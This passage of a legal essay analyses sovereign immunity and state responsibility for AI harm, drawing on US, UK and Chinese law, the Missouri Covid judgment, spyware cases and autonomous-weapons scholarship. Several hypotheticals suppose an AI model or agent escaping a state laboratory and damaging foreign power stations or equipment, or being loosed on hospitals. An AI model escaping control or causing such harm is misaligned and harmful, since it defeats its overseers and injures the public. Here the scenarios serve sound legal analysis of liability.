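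But the claim has to be about the commercial act itself. In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), a Saudi state hospital had recruited an American engineer in the United States. He reported safety defects at the hospital and, by his account, the police then jailed and tortured him. The Supreme Court accepted that hiring him was commercial but held that his claim was about police power, which is sovereign even when the police abuse it. By the same reasoning, a state that sells an AI model to American customers keeps its immunity when its police use that model to hunt dissidents.

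Training a model is harder to classify. Companies do it for profit, so a plaintiff could argue that it is commercial by nature even in a government laboratory. A judge might well answer that a laboratory that sells nothing is not in any market. Chinese judges have more room to find an activity sovereign, because China's law requires them to consider both its purpose and its nature. They could grant immunity for an AI service that a foreign government sold for reasons of national security.

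### The entire tort rule

A second FSIA exception covers torts by a foreign state or its employees that cause injury, death or property damage "occurring in the United States." It applies even to sovereign acts. In 1976 Chilean agents used a car bomb in Washington to kill Orlando Letelier, an exiled diplomat, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt. A federal court let the families sue Chile.

The FTCA excludes strict liability claims, but this exception covers them, according to the House committee's report on the bill. If a US state made laboratories strictly liable for advanced AI, as Weil proposes, a foreign government's laboratory there could in principle be liable without fault, while a federal laboratory in the same state could not.

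But American courts apply the exception only if the whole tort took place in the United States. The leading case is *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017). An Ethiopian-born American in Maryland had opened an email attachment carrying a spyware program called FinSpy. He alleged that Ethiopia used the program to record his internet calls and track his family's use of the computer. The appeals court in Washington held Ethiopia immune because the people behind the program were abroad when they formed their intent, wrote the code and began sending it, even though it infected a computer in Maryland. The court distinguished the case from the car bomb, where Chile's agents had acted on American soil.

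Neither tort waiver covers AI harm that crosses the American border. The US government is immune under the FTCA when the injury happens abroad, even if officials made the careless decision in Washington. The entire tort rule protects a foreign government that causes an injury in the United States if any part of its conduct happened abroad.

The FSIA's wording does not require the entire tort rule, since it never specifies where the wrongful act must take place. An American Bar Association working group recommended requiring only that a substantial part of the conduct occur in the United States. Keitner points out that international law does not require the rule either. But the United States has a reason to favor it, because it runs large cyber operations of its own and benefits if other countries' courts take an equally narrow view of when a foreign state can be sued.

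### A carve-out copied from another statute

Even a claim over a tort that happens wholly in the United States may fail, because the FSIA preserves immunity for discretionary functions. Congress copied that language from the FTCA, and courts have adopted the FTCA's two-step test as well. The Supreme Court has not yet considered the FSIA version.

Keitner argues that copying the FTCA's discretionary function exception into the FSIA was a mistake. The exception protects American taxpayers from unlimited claims and stops judges from second-guessing Congress and the president. Neither purpose applies when the defendant is a foreign government, and international law has no discretionary function exception. She wants Congress to delete the exception from the FSIA and, until then, wants courts to read it in light of the principles of foreign immunity.

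Her example of its effects is *Doe v. Holy See* (2009), a suit over a priest who was known to have molested children in Ireland and Chicago before the Vatican placed him in a parish in Oregon. An appeals court let the plaintiff sue over what the priest had allegedly done there, but held the Vatican immune from claims that it had wrongly kept him on, failed to supervise him and failed to warn the parish, because those decisions could have involved policy considerations. A foreign ministry that kept a dangerous AI system running at its consulate could make much the same argument.

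In 2020 a federal appeals court also applied the carve-out to a hacking case, holding Qatar immune from a claim that it had hacked an American fundraiser's emails and given them to journalists. The plaintiffs had not identified any binding rule that Qatar's agents broke, and the judges thought a campaign to influence American opinion involved policy choices.

The worry about exposing foreign states to too many kinds of tort suit is fair, but a carve-out for policy decisions seems a poor way to meet it. In a 1980s libel case against a Soviet newspaper, the trial judge did not want to expose foreign states to suits from which the American government was immune. A State Department lawyer told Congress in 1987 that domestic courts should not hear every kind of claim that somebody could call a tort, and gave military action as an example. But the equivalent provisions in the British statute, the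 2004 United Nations convention on immunity and China's law contain no carve-out for policy decisions, so the United States isn't reciprocating a protection that other countries give it.

Keitner's reform would help someone injured by a foreign government's laboratory in California. But it would do little for victims of systems that a state runs from its own territory, because the "entire tort" rule would still bar their claims.

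### Terrorism

Two more exceptions cover terrorism. The older one applies only to countries the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, and only to certain acts, including extrajudicial killing and aircraft sabotage. The claimant or victim generally must be American or have worked for the US government.

The other dates from 2016, when Congress wanted to help families of those killed on 11 September 2001 sue Saudi Arabia, but it applies to any foreign state. It covers physical injury to people or property from an act of international terrorism in the United States. The state's own wrongful act can have taken place anywhere, so the entire tort rule does not apply. If a state used an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to switch off ventilators in American hospitals and frighten the public, the victims might be able to sue.

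An accident would never qualify, because this exception excludes omissions and "mere negligence". It also excludes acts of war. Ordinary espionage is unlikely to qualify either, since it is meant to go unnoticed.

### The English spyware cases

English courts have reached the opposite conclusion from *Doe* on similar facts. Under section 5 of the State Immunity Act 1978, a foreign state has no immunity for death, personal injury or damage to tangible property "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom".

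Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist with asylum in Britain, sued Saudi Arabia in 2019. He alleged that it had infected his phones with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, and had organised a physical attack on him. In 2022 the High Court held that tampering with a phone in England was an act in England, wherever the operator was, and it expressly declined to follow the American entire tort cases. Saudi Arabia lost its appeal and took no further part, according to the UK High Court's *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. In 2026 Al-Masarir won about £3 million. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, describes this as the first successful judgment in Britain against a state for using spyware on a member of civil society. Al-Masarir told reporters he hoped the kingdom would pay "without the need for further enforcement action", according to Middle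 East Eye's *UK High Court orders Saudi Arabia pay dissident over Pegasus hack*.

The UK Supreme Court has since confirmed the principle in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026). Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, two Bahraini activists living in London, allege that Bahrain's agents hacked their computers and that discovering this caused them psychiatric injury. Bahrain argued that it was immune if the agents, or some of their acts, were outside Britain. On 27 July 2026 the court rejected this argument by three votes to two. Index on Censorship's *No more hiding behind borders Bahrain told* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that remote surveillance by foreign officials still involves "an infringement of UK territorial sovereignty". The activists now have to prove their allegations at trial.

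WilmerHale's *UK Supreme Court Holds That Foreign States Carrying Out Spyware and Hacking* (2026) calls the decision controversial, and it does go further than the treaties. Article 12 of the 2004 UN convention on state immunity removes immunity for injury only if the act took place at least partly in the country where the victim sues and its "author" was present there at the time. Under that rule Bahrain would probably have won, since the claim is about operators working from abroad. Too few states have ratified the convention for it to be in force. (An AI agent running on a server in London raises the question of who the author is. The likeliest answer is the official who launched it, since the agent is not a legal person.)

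China's law is closer to the British wording. Article 9 removes immunity for injury or property damage that a foreign state causes by an act in Chinese territory, and it does not require the person responsible to have been there. A Chinese court could therefore follow the English reasoning and allow a claim over an American AI agent that damaged computers in Shanghai from a base in Maryland. If Article 9 proved too narrow, the court could try Article 21, which lets China reduce the immunity of any state that gives China less immunity than Chinese law provides.

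Section 5 and Article 9 require injury to a person or damage to property, so they don't help people who lose only money. If a state's AI agent emptied a bank's accounts in London without injuring anyone or damaging property, section 5 would not apply.

### Armed forces

States have stronger immunity for military acts than for spying. Many of the Nazi crimes at issue in Germany's 2012 case against Italy took place in Italy, so Italy also argued that states have no immunity for injuries they cause in the country where the victim sues. The International Court of Justice held only that a state remains immune for what its armed forces and cooperating state bodies do on another state's territory during an armed conflict. It did not decide whether immunity also covers other sovereign acts that injure people there, such as peacetime hacking, which left the English judges free to rule as they did.

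National laws tend to take the same position. The British Act's exceptions to immunity, including section 5, do not apply to what foreign forces do while they are in the United Kingdom. Ukraine is an exception. In 2022 its Supreme Court held that Russia could not plead immunity from claims by victims of the invasion, although those judgments are hard to collect while most of Russia's reachable property is frozen in other countries. Germany, or any state whose autonomous drones hit the wrong building in a war, could argue that the Ukrainian ruling conflicts with the judgment Germany won in 2012.

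### Four cases compared

The table applies these rules to four kinds of AI harm. In each, the victims are in the country where they sue and the defendant is a foreign state or its company.

| What happens | Exception it may meet in a US court | Where the US claim fails | In an English court |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state-owned company sells a diagnostic model that injures patients | Commercial activity | It can go ahead, but victims can normally collect only from the company's own property | It can go ahead, because selling the service was not a sovereign act |
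| A state agency abroad sends an AI agent that shuts down a hospital | Tort, or terrorism if the aim was to frighten the public | The tort claim fails the entire tort rule. The terrorism claim fails if the aim was espionage or the attack was an act of war | It can go ahead after *Shehabi* for death, injury or physical damage, but not for lost income alone |
| A military drone picks the wrong target | Tort | It fails the entire tort rule if the operators were abroad, and the choice of target may be discretionary. The terrorism exception excludes mistakes and acts of war | International law requires immunity if this happens in an armed conflict, and section 5 does not cover forces present in Britain |
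| An agent escapes from a state laboratory abroad and damages equipment | Tort, or commercial activity if the laboratory sells its models | The tort claim fails the entire tort rule, and decisions about safety may be discretionary. The terrorism exception excludes negligence | Uncertain, because Bahrain allegedly hacked its targets on purpose, whereas nobody at the laboratory chose to act in Britain |

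### Missouri v. China

The closest thing to a real test of the laboratory case is a lawsuit over Covid-19. On 21 April 2020 Missouri sued nine Chinese defendants: the Chinese state, three of its ministries and commissions, the Communist Party, the governments of Hubei province and the city of Wuhan, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. None appeared in court to defend the case.

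Three of Missouri's four claims were for creating a public nuisance, letting the virus spread, and abnormally dangerous activity, the doctrine that Weil would apply to training advanced AI. The fourth accused China of hoarding masks, gloves and other protective equipment while hiding how dangerous the virus was. The trial judge dismissed all four because China was immune. In 2024 a divided appeals court revived only the hoarding claim. It reasoned that hoarding was commercial because private parties can hoard goods too, and that Missouri had sufficiently alleged a direct effect in the United States.

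The claims about the spread of the virus failed, but a claim about the trade in masks survived. Victims of AI harm could see similar results. If a model escaped from a Chinese state laboratory and damaged American power stations, a claim over the escape would probably fail. A claim that a state-owned supplier had bought up replacement transformers to raise the price might succeed, but it would cover only a small part of the harm.

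In *Missouri v PRC* (2025), Missouri changed the legal basis of the hoarding claim shortly before trial from tort to antitrust law, which allows a court to triple the damages. An expert for Missouri estimated that the hoarding would cost the state $8.04 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051. Missouri had also paid about $123 million extra for equipment. On 7 March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri added these sums, tripled the total and entered a default judgment (one against a party that has not appeared) for $24,488,825,457.

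The FSIA allows a default judgment against a foreign state only if the claimant produces "evidence satisfactory to the court". The judge accepted Missouri's evidence as true because nobody had contradicted it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* finds several problems with the result. The opinion does not discuss how to separate the effect of the hoarding from other causes of the pandemic's damage in Missouri, such as the state's own late stay-at-home order. It also treats the nine defendants as a single body, although proof that a ministry restricted exports does not make a virology institute liable. And tripling the damages may violate the FSIA's ban on punitive damages against a foreign state. China could have raised these strong objections, but it stayed away, which let it avoid submitting to an American court and handing over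 evidence but left Missouri's figures unchallenged.

Mississippi won an even larger default judgment, for more than $25 billion, on 14 November 2025. The judge found actual damages of just over $4 billion. Most of the rest came from a penalty of $1,000 for each of 20,836,254 pieces of protective equipment that China had allegedly hoarded, or about $20.8 billion. The penalty for each death was $500. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) argues that the FSIA forbids such penalties, which make up most of the judgment, against all of the five defendants except the virology institute.

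### Which property the winner can take

Under the FSIA, immunity from execution is broader than immunity from suit, so winning does not entitle Missouri to seize whatever Chinese property it can find. The rules also differ for a state and for its separate agencies.

A foreign state's own property is immune unless the state uses it commercially in the United States and one of several further conditions applies. The relevant condition here is that the state used the property for the activity the claim is about. Missouri can therefore take a warehouse that the Chinese government owns and used to hoard masks, but not US government bonds that China holds as savings. Transnational Litigation Blog could not identify any property that would meet the condition.

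A judgment against an agency or state-owned company is easier to collect. If the agency or company does business in the United States, creditors can take any of its property there, even property unrelated to the harm. The Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are therefore the most exposed of Missouri's defendants, if they do business in the country at all.

A creditor can collect only from the property of the defendant it won against. In the *Bancec* case of 1983, the Supreme Court held that American courts must normally treat a state and its companies as separate legal persons. In 2011 an appeals court applied that rule and refused to let two people with a judgment against China collect it from Chinese state-owned banks. Courts make exceptions if a state controls a company so closely that the company is its agent, or if treating them as separate would amount to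 fraud or injustice. Missouri's attorney general, Catherine Hanaway, has promised to start by collecting from "Chinese-owned assets, including farmland". Missouri can take farmland from a Chinese owner only if that owner is one of the defendants. Smithfield Foods, a pork producer with operations in Missouri, has a private Chinese owner and was never a defendant, so the judgment does not reach its property.

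The separateness rule can put a rich state's AI service in the same position as Shavell's firm. Suppose a government puts its commercial AI service into a state-owned company with $10 million in American assets, and the service causes $100 million of harm. The victims can sue the company and seize everything it owns in the United States, but normally not the government's own property. The company therefore has the same reason to underspend on safety as any private firm with $10 million. If the government had run the service itself from a data centre it owned in Virginia, the victims could at least have tried to seize the data centre.

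People who win under the tort exception have an even harder time collecting. Their claims are not based on a commercial activity, so no state property can meet the condition that it was used for the activity behind the claim. Letelier's and Moffitt's families won a judgment of about $5 million against Chile and tried to collect it from the Chilean national airline, which had allegedly carried the assassin and his explosives, but an appeals court refused to allow this in 1984. Chile eventually made an ex gratia payment after an agreement between the two governments. In 1987 a State Department lawyer acknowledged to Congress that the gap between the right to sue and the right to collect might be wider than Congress had intended.

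English law is more favourable to creditors. Anyone with a judgment against a state can take property that the state uses for commercial purposes in the United Kingdom, even if the property has no connection with the claim. Al-Masarir could in principle pursue a commercial property in London that the Saudi state itself owns, but not its embassy.

### Missouri tries to collect

On 19 November 2025, Missouri Attorney General Hanaway asked the State Department to deliver the judgment to the Chinese government through diplomatic channels, a step Missouri must complete before it can seize any assets. Her office's *Attorney General Hanaway Advances Toward Securing Missouri's Historic $24 Billion Judgment* describes the judgment as punishing China for "unleashing and worsening" the pandemic, but the court found China liable for hoarding.

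The request left out the Communist Party, the virology institute and the Academy of Sciences. Missouri had served the original lawsuit on those three by email, which was probably invalid because China objects to such service under the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court papers abroad, and Chinese law does not let private parties serve papers that way. In May 2026 another federal appeals court ruled in a trademark case that the convention prohibits email service in China, according to IP Update. That ruling does not bind the courts in Missouri, but it weakens the judgment against the agencies whose property would be easiest to seize.

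In April 2025 Wuhan's city government, the virology institute and the Academy of Sciences had already filed their own lawsuit in Wuhan, accusing Missouri and two of its former attorneys general of defamation. They asked for an apology and 356.44 billion yuan, about $50.5 billion when Missouri announced the suit in December. Hanaway called it "a stalling tactic". *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the court formally accepted the case in a notice published on 3 November 2026 and that Hanaway is now also a defendant. By then a weaker dollar had raised the claim's dollar value to $53.4 billion.

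Immunity should also be an obstacle for the Chinese plaintiffs. China's law extends it to parts of a foreign state, such as Missouri, and to officials exercising sovereign authority. The exception in Article 9 covers only acts in China, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *China’s Covid Countersuit* doubts that Missouri did anything there. It doesn't expect that to stop a Wuhan court in such a political case, particularly since the court could rely on reciprocity instead. Collecting a judgment would be as hard for Wuhan as for Missouri. Chinese law lets a winning plaintiff seize a foreign state's property only if it is in China, in commercial use and connected to the lawsuit, and Missouri probably has no such property.

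Two Chinese defendants have also stopped ignoring the American case. On 31 August 2026, Hubei province and the Academy of Sciences, through the American law firm White & Case, asked the Missouri court to cancel the judgment and dismiss the suit. The fullest account is The Epoch Times' *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026), from an outlet hostile to Beijing. It reports that the two defendants deny the court's power to hear the claims against them, and argue that the judgment interferes in foreign affairs and that Missouri never showed that any defendant broke a contract to ship equipment to the United States. Missouri replied that the challenge came too late.

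If the judgment stands, Missouri's lawyers could still cause trouble by trying to seize property that the law protects. Transnational Litigation Blog warns that if they persuaded a judge to hand over US treasury bonds belonging to the Chinese government, China could respond under Article 21 by removing protection from American property in China. That property would not have to belong to Missouri, because under international law the United States is responsible for what Missouri does.

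## When international law holds a state responsible for AI harm

The United States is responsible for Missouri's conduct because Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers the organs of a country's territorial units as well as those of its central government. In 1999 the International Court of Justice applied this rule to Arizona, which was about to execute a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. The court ordered the United States to take every measure it could to stop the execution, and said that the governor of Arizona had to act in line with the country's international undertakings. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day. The rule applies even if a constitution gives the central government no power over such a governor, according to the International Law Commission's (2007) commentary on the Articles.

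A state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach of international law, so the FTCA's combat exception does not affect whether the strike on the Minab school broke international law.

A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Fault and damage are necessary only if the particular obligation requires them. A state that has promised by treaty to pass a law breaks the treaty by not passing it, even if nobody suffers. So a state could in principle break international law through a reckless AI programme that has not yet hurt anyone.

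States have never turned the Articles into a treaty. The General Assembly commended them to governments in 2001 and has done so again since. Courts use them anyway. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) counts 154 instances up to January 2010 in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies had referred to the Articles, their earlier drafts or the commentary.

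### Whose conduct it is

Attribution is simplest for the armed forces. Even an officer who commits a crime for his own benefit can make his state responsible. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means available to them only because of that status. If an officer in a cyber unit points the unit's hacking agent at a foreign company that owes him money, the intrusion is probably the state's act under the reasoning in *Caire*. It is not the state's act if he uses an agent he bought himself and runs it from home in his own name.

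Whether a nationalised laboratory's conduct counts as the state's depends heavily on the laboratory's legal form. If the government absorbs the laboratory into its defence ministry, the laboratory becomes part of a state organ, and everything it does in an official capacity, including selling its products, is the state's conduct. The distinction between sovereign and commercial acts, which decides many immunity cases, does not affect attribution.

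If the government instead buys all the shares and leaves the company in place, international law normally treats the company as separate, much as American courts do under *Bancec*. The International Law Commission cites claims that American companies brought against Iran after its revolution. When a state-owned oil company seized property, the tribunal hearing those claims did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct it. The tribunal did attribute conduct to the state in other cases, where the state had used its control of a company to bring about a particular result. So if a government, as shareholder, ordered its laboratory to skip a safety test and beat a foreign rival to release, the decision would probably be attributed to the government, but not if the managers skipped the test to save money.

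Under Article 5, a state is also responsible for what such a company does when it exercises public authority given to it by law. In the Commission's example of a railway company with police powers, the state is responsible for how the company polices its trains but not for how it sells tickets or buys trains. If the law let a state-owned laboratory decide visa applications with its model, the state would be responsible for those decisions, but training the next model looks more like buying trains. Article 5 can also cover a wholly private company, as it sometimes does with firms that run prisons, but the law has to give the company public authority, and a licence to operate is not enough.

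For a contractor, Article 8 requires only one of three links (instructions, direction or control), but the link must concern the specific conduct that caused the harm. For example, a ministry might hire a company to map a neighbouring state's electricity grid with an AI agent. If the ministry tells the company to enter the grid's control system, the entry is the ministry's act. If the ministry asks only for a map drawn from public data, but the company breaks in to save time, a tribunal would ask whether the break-in was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. In general, a state that gives lawful instructions does not take on the risk that somebody will carry them out unlawfully.

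Article 8 has almost the opposite effect to the American rules on contractors. The government directions that protect a supplier from liability under *Boyle* and *Hencely* also make its conduct attributable to the state under Article 8. A vague contract therefore leaves the supplier open to liability in American courts, while protecting the government from responsibility under international law.

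An independent company's act can become the state's if the state adopts it, but under Article 11 mere approval is not enough. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the seizure as Iran's act, although Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy. Holding the hostages became an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and other authorities kept it going to put pressure on Washington. If a private laboratory's AI agent knocked out a hostile government's television network, a minister calling it good news would not make it the state's act, but a minister telling the company to keep the network down would.

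### Why funding is not control

Governments give AI companies money, land, electricity and contracts, and urge them to move faster. Under a test the International Court of Justice set in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), none of this makes the companies' conduct attributable to the state. The contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, depended heavily on American money, weapons and training. Nicaragua argued that the United States was therefore responsible for everything they did, including abuses against civilians.

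In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that heavy subsidies, and even general control over a force that depended on American support, did not prove that the United States had directed the force's abuses. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. Under the same test, a claimant in an AI case would have to show that officials directed the particular deployment or attack that did the damage. A billion-dollar grant to the company responsible would not show that, nor would a presidential speech about winning the AI race.

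The test is strict so that a state doesn't have to answer for the independent decisions of everyone it subsidises. But it also gives governments a reason to avoid close involvement with the groups they support. In the 1999 *Tadić* case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried to loosen the test. It held that "overall control" of an organised armed group is enough, meaning that the state helps to plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as paying for them. In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, Zigane prefers this version for armed groups that use AI. She argues that opaque algorithms and weakened chains of decision make it extremely hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation.

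The law probably doesn't support her position, although the difficulty is real. The International Law Commission noted that *Tadić* concerned an individual's criminal guilt and whether a conflict was international. In 2007 the International Court of Justice kept effective control as the test for state responsibility in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. The overall control test would not cover most AI companies anyway, because it was designed for organised armed groups with a military hierarchy.

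A state that only provides funding is still responsible for providing it. In *Nicaragua*, the Court held that arming and financing the contras was an unlawful intervention, regardless of who was responsible for their abuses. Under Article 16, a state is also responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin gives the example of a state that supplies AI-generated targets to an ally and continues after learning that the ally attacks them without adequate human checks. Zigane thinks American aid to Israel already meets the conditions of Article 16, partly because it is meant to support Israel's military operations. The United States would presumably contest this, because a state can intend to support an ally's operations without intending to help with the unlawful ones.

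### Autonomous weapons and human decisions

So far, a person has always done the harm or ordered it. Boutin argues that this is essential because only human conduct, whether one person's or a group's, counts under the Articles. An autonomous weapon might therefore seem to create a gap in responsibility, since the person beside it may have had no real influence on what it did.

Boutin looks further up the chain of command for the relevant conduct. If a soldier uses image recognition to aid his eyesight, that conduct is still his decision to fire. If an air-defence system fires automatically at incoming threats, it is the decision to switch the system on and the limits set for it. The difficult cases are systems that recommend targets faster than an operator can assess them, because his formal approval of each target may mean little. Boutin would then attribute the harm based on the decision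 to adopt and deploy the system. The people who made that decision could have asked how reliable the system was and how much supervision it needed. Since commanders and ministers are organs of the state, she finds no gap in state responsibility.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) reaches the same conclusion using a hypothetical case. A state called Alpha guards a base abroad with a weapon system that looks for armed people behaving in a hostile way. After dark, villagers fleeing an attack approach the base carrying machetes for protection and ignore the warnings. In one version, the system flags them, human sentries confirm the threat and the commander orders the shooting. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without human approval. Pacholska attributes even the second shooting to Alpha, because the commander chose to use a weapon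 that he could not trust to engage only lawful targets.

Some scholars object that a state cannot be responsible for what a fully autonomous machine does unless the state has direct and effective control over it. This objection seems to apply a test meant for private persons to the state's own equipment. When an army fires a shell, the firing is the army's act, whether or not the army can control the shell afterward.

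Boutin doubts whether her approach would work for a future system that evolves beyond human control, because the link to any human decision might become too weak. One answer would be to treat the system as an agent of the state. Pacholska favours this for fully autonomous weapons, though she says it would change the law. Her concern is partly fairness to the commander. If the state is responsible only when he has done wrong, he may face a military court over a complex weapon that passed its legal review and then malfunctioned in conditions it had been tested for. Boutin is uneasy because calling a machine an agent suggests that it has some kind of moral standing. Pacholska replies that the label would apply only within the law of state responsibility. That limit would probably keep the label from implying moral standing, since the law already attributes conduct to states without supposing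 that states have minds.

A more practical problem is that the person who made the crucial mistake may not work for the state. Boutin includes developers among the people whose decisions count, but the developers of most advanced models work for private companies. If a supplier hid a flaw and the officers who bought and deployed the system did everything they reasonably could, the careless conduct was the supplier's and probably can't be attributed to the state under Article 8. The officers' decision to deploy the system can be attributed to the state, but it may not have broken any rule.

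### An accident is not in itself a wrong

The harder question is usually whether the deployment broke a rule. The Articles leave it to treaties and customary law to set out what states must do, and no general obligation requires a state to ensure that its technology never injures foreigners.

In war, the central obligation is the principle of distinction, which forbids making civilians the object of attack. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, including checking the target. Pacholska considers it defensible to say that an honest and reasonable mistake violates neither rule. In the version with sentries, Alpha may therefore have broken no law if the commander had no other feasible way to check, even though he ordered the shooting of civilians. She relies partly on a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian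 property but found no sign that Eritrea had meant to target civilians. Other scholars read the principle as objective, so that an attack on civilians is unlawful however it came about. Pacholska describes the support for her view in case law and practice as modest.

The legality of a strike based on false information depends on whether the commander did enough to verify the information, regardless of whether it came from an AI model or a sentry. Pacholska cites the 2015 American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as unlawful because the attackers failed to take all feasible precautions. If the reports of the military's preliminary findings are right, officers did not check the Minab target against current images. In that case, the Minab strike was unlawful for the same reason, and the United States is responsible for it under international law.

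In peacetime the rules are less certain. Suppose a model escapes from a government laboratory and gets into a foreign power station. The foreign state could argue that another state's agency violated its sovereignty by entering its infrastructure without permission, even if by accident, because intention is irrelevant unless the obligation requires it. But states disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule for computer operations. The British government has said since 2018 that it is not, a position in tension with the UK Supreme Court's reasoning in *Shehabi* that remote surveillance infringes British territorial sovereignty.

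Even this argument fails for a private laboratory, because the company's intrusion isn't the state's act. The only remaining basis for holding the state responsible is its duty of due diligence.

### Due diligence, from a smelter to the climate

The duty goes back to a smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted across the border and damaged crops and forests in Washington. A private company owned the smelter, but the United States brought the claim against Canada. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The arbitrators didn't mention reasonable care, so the rule reads almost like strict liability. They had an easier task than most tribunals, because Canada had agreed to the arbitration and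 had already accepted liability for earlier damage.

Later cases made it a duty to take care. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The judges said every state has an "obligation not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights.

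In the Corfu Channel case, Britain had to prove that Albania "knowingly" allowed the danger, because the Court refused to assume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory. But the Court let Britain rely on inference, since Albania controlled both the coast and the evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, so nobody could have laid a minefield there unnoticed. A government whose citizens were harmed by a foreign laboratory's AI model would also need to rely on inference, since the records would be on the laboratory's servers in its home country.

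In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina complained about a large mill that a Finnish company had built on the Uruguayan bank of a shared river. The Court held that the duty to prevent harm requires a state to use all the means at its disposal to stop activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. The state must adopt adequate rules, enforce them vigilantly and monitor private operators. It must also require an environmental impact assessment before any industrial project that may have a significant effect across a border. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties under a river treaty by not informing the joint river commission in time. But Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had neglected its duty to prevent pollution, and the mill kept running.

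In July 2025 the Court applied this body of law to climate change, a much larger problem. Its unanimous advisory opinion held that customary law requires every state to use all the means at its disposal to prevent activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant harm to the climate system. Three parts of the opinion bear on AI.

The standard is strict because the science shows that the danger is grave. It also varies with a state's capabilities, so a rich, technically advanced country has to do more than a poor one. Applied to AI, the standard would put the heaviest burden on the United States and China.

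The Court held that a state can be responsible if it fails to regulate the emissions of companies within its jurisdiction. The wrongful conduct is the state's own failure to regulate, so the companies' conduct does not have to be attributable to the state, and the effective control test does not have to be met.

The Court treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a state may not delay measures against serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is incomplete.

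It is debatable how much of this applies to AI. The opinion interprets a duty to protect the environment, which many AI accidents would not harm. The duty might cover a model that opened the gates of a dam, but it would not cover one that emptied bank accounts. *Corfu Channel* is not limited to environmental harm, but it requires knowledge, and states disagree about how it applies to computers. France and the Netherlands accept a binding duty of due diligence for harmful cyber operations from their territory. Britain, Israel and the United States do not, and UN negotiators have so far agreed only on a voluntary norm.

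The Court could also rely on decades of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments approve, and on treaties that spell out what cutting emissions involves. Neither exists for advanced AI, so a government accused of doing too little could reply that nobody has agreed on what would be enough. That reply is weaker for ordinary precautions, such as isolating a dangerous system during tests, than for disputed ones, such as halting training. The climate opinion's method probably applies to AI harm that is physical, serious and foreseeable. Whether its strict standard also applies is less certain for now, because that standard rests on a scientific consensus that does not exist for AI.

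### A duty to prevent catastrophe?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go much further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but that most accept the probability is not zero. In one 2022 survey, over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues then apply the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delay if the harm could be irreversible. They regard this as a general principle of international law that began in environmental law and now covers any existential risk. They connect it to the right to life, since human rights law obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives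 as well as not to kill them. They conclude that this duty includes regulating AI before anyone can prove that it is dangerous.

The right to life is the most promising basis in human rights law for holding a state responsible for AI harm. States owe human rights duties mainly to people within their own jurisdiction, which is usually an obstacle to claims over cross-border harm. That obstacle would not apply to human extinction, because the state's own population would die too. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, already reads the right to life as requiring states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats. But China, one of the two leading AI powers, has signed the covenant without ratifying it and so is not bound by its terms.

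The precautionary principle has weaker legal support. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its legal scope, and the International Court of Justice has been slow to treat it as a separate rule. The Court's climate opinion helps their argument by making precaution part of due diligence, so a state bound by due diligence must take precautions even without a separate principle. The opinion is less helpful on the level of risk required, because the Court was dealing with harm that is already happening and that scientists have measured. If any probability above zero were enough, states would have a duty to regulate almost any powerful technology, including some that might prevent other disasters. A tribunal would want evidence of a specific way the harm could happen.

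Another question is what the duty would require. Druzin and colleagues wrote that existing regulation dealt with privacy, consumer safety and similar risks but not with extinction. That is less true now. California passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models in September 2025, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among the risks that developers should assess. A government could cite such measures to argue that it has regulated. Whether they are good enough is a technical judgment, and courts usually defer to governments on those.

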